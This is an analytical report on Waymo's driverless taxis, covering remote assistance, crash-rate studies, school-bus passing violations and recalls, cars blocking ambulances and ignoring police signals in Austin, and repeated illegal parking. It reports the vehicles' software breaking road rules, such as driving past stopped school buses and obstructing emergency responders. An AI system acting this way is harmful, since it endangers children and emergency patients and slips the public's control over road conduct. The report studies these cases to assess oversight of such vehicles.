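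Waymo's staff do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends them a specific question and can use or reject the answer. Waymo's letter to Markey describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An exchange usually takes seconds, and the software resolves most questions before anyone replies. Staff cannot steer the cars. They have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February they had used it only in training. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

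How often the staff help is unknown because all seven companies refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time for a fleet that provides more than 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most about 106 seconds of staff time per ride on average. That is too little for a person to guide every car throughout its ride, but it would allow several exchanges per ride if each lasted ten seconds.

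Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is how safe the car and its remote assistant are together. A Waymo has an operator whenever a person's answer determines what it does next, though "driver" seems too strong a word for someone who mostly answers questions. Its record therefore reflects both the software and the staff.

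### Crash rates

Waymo's driverless taxis have a good record on collisions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymos drove with nobody behind the wheel. It compares their rates of eleven types of crash with human benchmarks built from state mileage figures and police crash reports. According to a summary of the results on the website Human Progress, Waymos had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Waymo has since published figures for about 170 million miles, which show 92% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries.

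The comparison has several limits. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo has to estimate them, as the industry newsletter EVwire points out. The benchmarks on Waymo's safety data page cover only surface streets, not freeways. The mileage figures also come from Waymo itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not depend on that mileage because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It finds that the results of the two approaches agree in direction, although its own method cannot show how often crashes happen.

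Another worry is that average drivers often have old cars without modern safety equipment. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles therefore also compared Waymos with the newest human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymos had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of benchmark.

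However, crash figures test only one of the reasons a car should follow, avoiding collisions, which everyone shares. They leave out much of what else the public wants from a driver. The Verge Today (2026) notes that blocked intersections and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the data that Waymo must report to the federal government. Crash rates also exclude cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

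### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped for such buses but drove on too soon. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

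The software made a factual error, because the car was not obstructing anyone. It also ranked two public reasons wrongly, putting the aim of not delaying a bus above the duty to stay still while children might be crossing. The feature responsible was already in the software before August, but it did no visible harm until the predictions changed. The cars had obeyed earlier partly because their predictions happened not to trigger the wrong priority, so a clean record would not have exposed the fault, as with the snow detector.

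Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The violations continued after the update, for at least one reason unrelated to the original fault. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote staff a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No",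 and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

In this case the software followed the law until a human agent misinformed it. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car had asked the agent for the fact it needed to judge that advice. A rule to wait until the bus retracted its arms would have worked better than relying on the agent.

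On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymos. Most of the school-bus incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked, although schools closing for the summer could also partly explain the lack of citations.

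### Emergency scenes in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people at a bar in central Austin. A Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. Waymo said the car was trying to make a U-turn because the road was blocked (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin 6th Street shooting*). A police officer got in and told Waymo's remote worker that the car had to move (Natario, 2026, *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders in Austin*). The officer then drove it into a parking garage, within two minutes of arriving (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

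Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymos at a nearby junction with ambulances queuing behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that firefighters and police waved the cars on for several minutes while the traffic light changed repeatedly. The cars moved only after someone contacted remote assistance. City officials said the first blockage had not affected patients' care.

Much of what went wrong was familiar, and the cars at the junction failed mainly to recognise or apply an existing rule. Drivers learn that a police officer's signals override the lights, but Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told a council hearing that driverless cars had struggled with this since July 2023 and complied more with lights than with officers. The city also expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergencies. On the night of the shooting, Waymo closed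 off a much smaller area, and did so late.

The U-turn is a better example of an unforeseen case. Turning round at a closed road is usually sensible. It was a bad idea here because ambulances were about to need the whole street, which a person might have guessed from the sirens and the running crowd. Another unforeseen case occurred during San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, when a Waymo with two passengers drove over an exploding firework, as DeGeurin reports.

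The hand signals also complicate the idea of following public rules without a driver. A traffic light applies a decision the city made long ago, and the law lets an officer override it on the spot. A car that obeys the light and ignores the officer is following a public instruction that no longer applies. So even a vehicle with no operator has to respond to people on the scene who have public authority. The night bus would need this ability to follow the law.

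Waymo's cars may still be unable to follow some public rules without a driver. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF While Another Drives Around With Ticket* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video from November in which a Waymo appears to try to pass patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

### Parking tickets

San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets since January* (2026). The total for 2024 was 589. Waymo's Bay Area fleet also grew, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. But daily tickets rose by about 80% from 2025 to the first half of 2026, so the number per car has probably not fallen.

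The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The total works out to roughly $10 to $15 per car each week, which a taxi company can easily afford.

Waymo says it gets most of its tickets after dropping off passengers. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a car will stop in a restricted zone if the only alternative is a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Keeping people out of fast traffic is a public reason that can weigh against a parking rule. A shorter walk benefits the passenger and the company, but the city has already decided that it does not justify stopping there.

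Some of the tickets may have begun as mistakes. Maxwell reports that 2,038 were for parking in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and that cars received 577 on one stretch near Pier 39. The company's map may have been wrong about that kerb. But Waymo pays its tickets through a city programme for fleets, so it could see where they were issued, and engineers could presumably stop its cars from parking there. Leaving the error in place after several hundred tickets looks like a decision to pay the fines. The company says it is working to improve its parking.

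The pattern is similar in Austin, on a smaller scale. Waymo has received 83 parking citations there since 2024, 64 of them for tow-away zones, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* interprets the repetition as a fault in the system rather than separate errors. A company could also discover such a fault and put off the repair because the fines are small.

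Many human drivers also park illegally and treat the fine as a price, but Waymo's choices apply to a whole fleet. Where the company tolerates illegal parking, its cars track the company's balance of costs and convenience, and the parking law affects them only through the cost of fines.

### Who stepped in

| Incident | What went wrong | Who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Software misjudged that it was obstructing the bus and moved off | Engineers, weeks later |
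| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Remote agent gave a wrong answer | Nobody at the time |
| Car blocking Nueces Street | Car tried to turn round in an ambulance's path | Police officer, by driving it |
| Cars queuing at the junction | Cars did not follow hand signals | Remote staff, after a call |
| Parking | Cars stopped in forbidden places | Nobody; the company paid |

The two Austin street blockages support having a human within reach, since each lasted for minutes until a person ended it. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) treats the first as showing the limits of remote supervision, because the person who moved the car was a police officer who happened to be there. An empty vehicle that nobody could drive from inside would have stayed longer. In the January school-bus case, however, a human caused the software to abandon a correct response, so having someone to ask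 helps only if that person has more accurate information than the software.

None of this shows that a person should watch every journey. As far as outsiders can tell, most rides needed no human intervention, and an attendant would have done little to prevent the parking tickets if the company had told its cars to stop in those places.

### Public reasons or penalties

Waymo changed its software within two months of the first school-bus case, while its parking tickets kept rising. Two explanations fit these facts. The company may respond to public reasons in proportion to their weight, since a child's life matters more than a tour bus's parking space. Or it may respond to penalties, since a federal investigation can lead to a recall and damage the whole business, while a parking ticket costs $115.

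The timing does not distinguish between them either. Waymo noticed the first case before any citation for this fault and before the investigation opened, which suggests it was looking for such errors voluntarily. But it decided on the software change on 30 October, 13 days after NHTSA began investigating.

In Austin, the public had a strong reason to restrict driverless taxis but no power to enforce a restriction. In November 2025 the city's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Texas does not let cities regulate driverless vehicles, and the district could only issue tickets. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that the company at first denied that its cars were a threat to pupils. Waymo paid every ticket on time, 25 of them between August and March, but the violations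 continued. Pickford said human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. If that was true, the pause the district requested might have moved passengers into more dangerous vehicles. But Waymo itself weighed the request against that risk, and nobody local could overrule it.

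A company that follows rules to avoid penalties can still be under public control. Lawmakers set penalties partly so that people with other priorities will act on the public's reasons, and a bus driver who keeps to the speed limit for fear of a fine is still obeying the council. But this control is only as strong as the penalty. If a fine costs less than compliance, the company can decide whether to comply, and a reason with no penalty attached may have no effect.

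### What the record leaves open

Waymo's crash rates make it hard to argue that a car without a driver must be dangerous. But like the matching records of the three buses, they do not show who controls the vehicle. It is also impossible to say how well the software follows public rules on its own, because the amount of remote help it gets is unknown.

The record provides a little evidence about tracing. According to the recall filing, Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault, a Field Safety Committee ordered the update and a Safety Board decided on the recall. So some people at Waymo came to understand the fault and had the power to correct it across the fleet. The filing does not show that any one of them met the tracing condition before the fault appeared.

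The figures Markey asked for would help most. They cover how often cars request help per mile and how often the answer changes what the cars do. Engineers could then replay a sample of those requests in simulation, once with no answer and once with a wrong one. If the cars usually did something lawful and sensible anyway, that would be much better evidence for a vehicle without an operator than another hundred million miles of low crash rates.

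Regulators could also publish violations per encounter alongside violations by human drivers in the same places. Some of this information exists, since Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. For supervised driving systems, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends studying near misses, harsh braking and manoeuvres that force others to react. The same data would show whether driverless cars avoid crashes partly because other people get out of their way.

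San Francisco could test whether penalties explain Waymo's behaviour without putting anyone in danger. It could choose several kerbs where Waymos often stop illegally and assign them at random to three groups. In the first group, the city would only write to the company to explain whom the cars were obstructing. In the second, it would raise the fine without explanation, and in the third it would change nothing. If tickets fell where the city only sent letters, that would suggest that the company responds to the city's reasons. If they fell only where the fine went up, the city would at least know a fine large enough to change where the cars stop.
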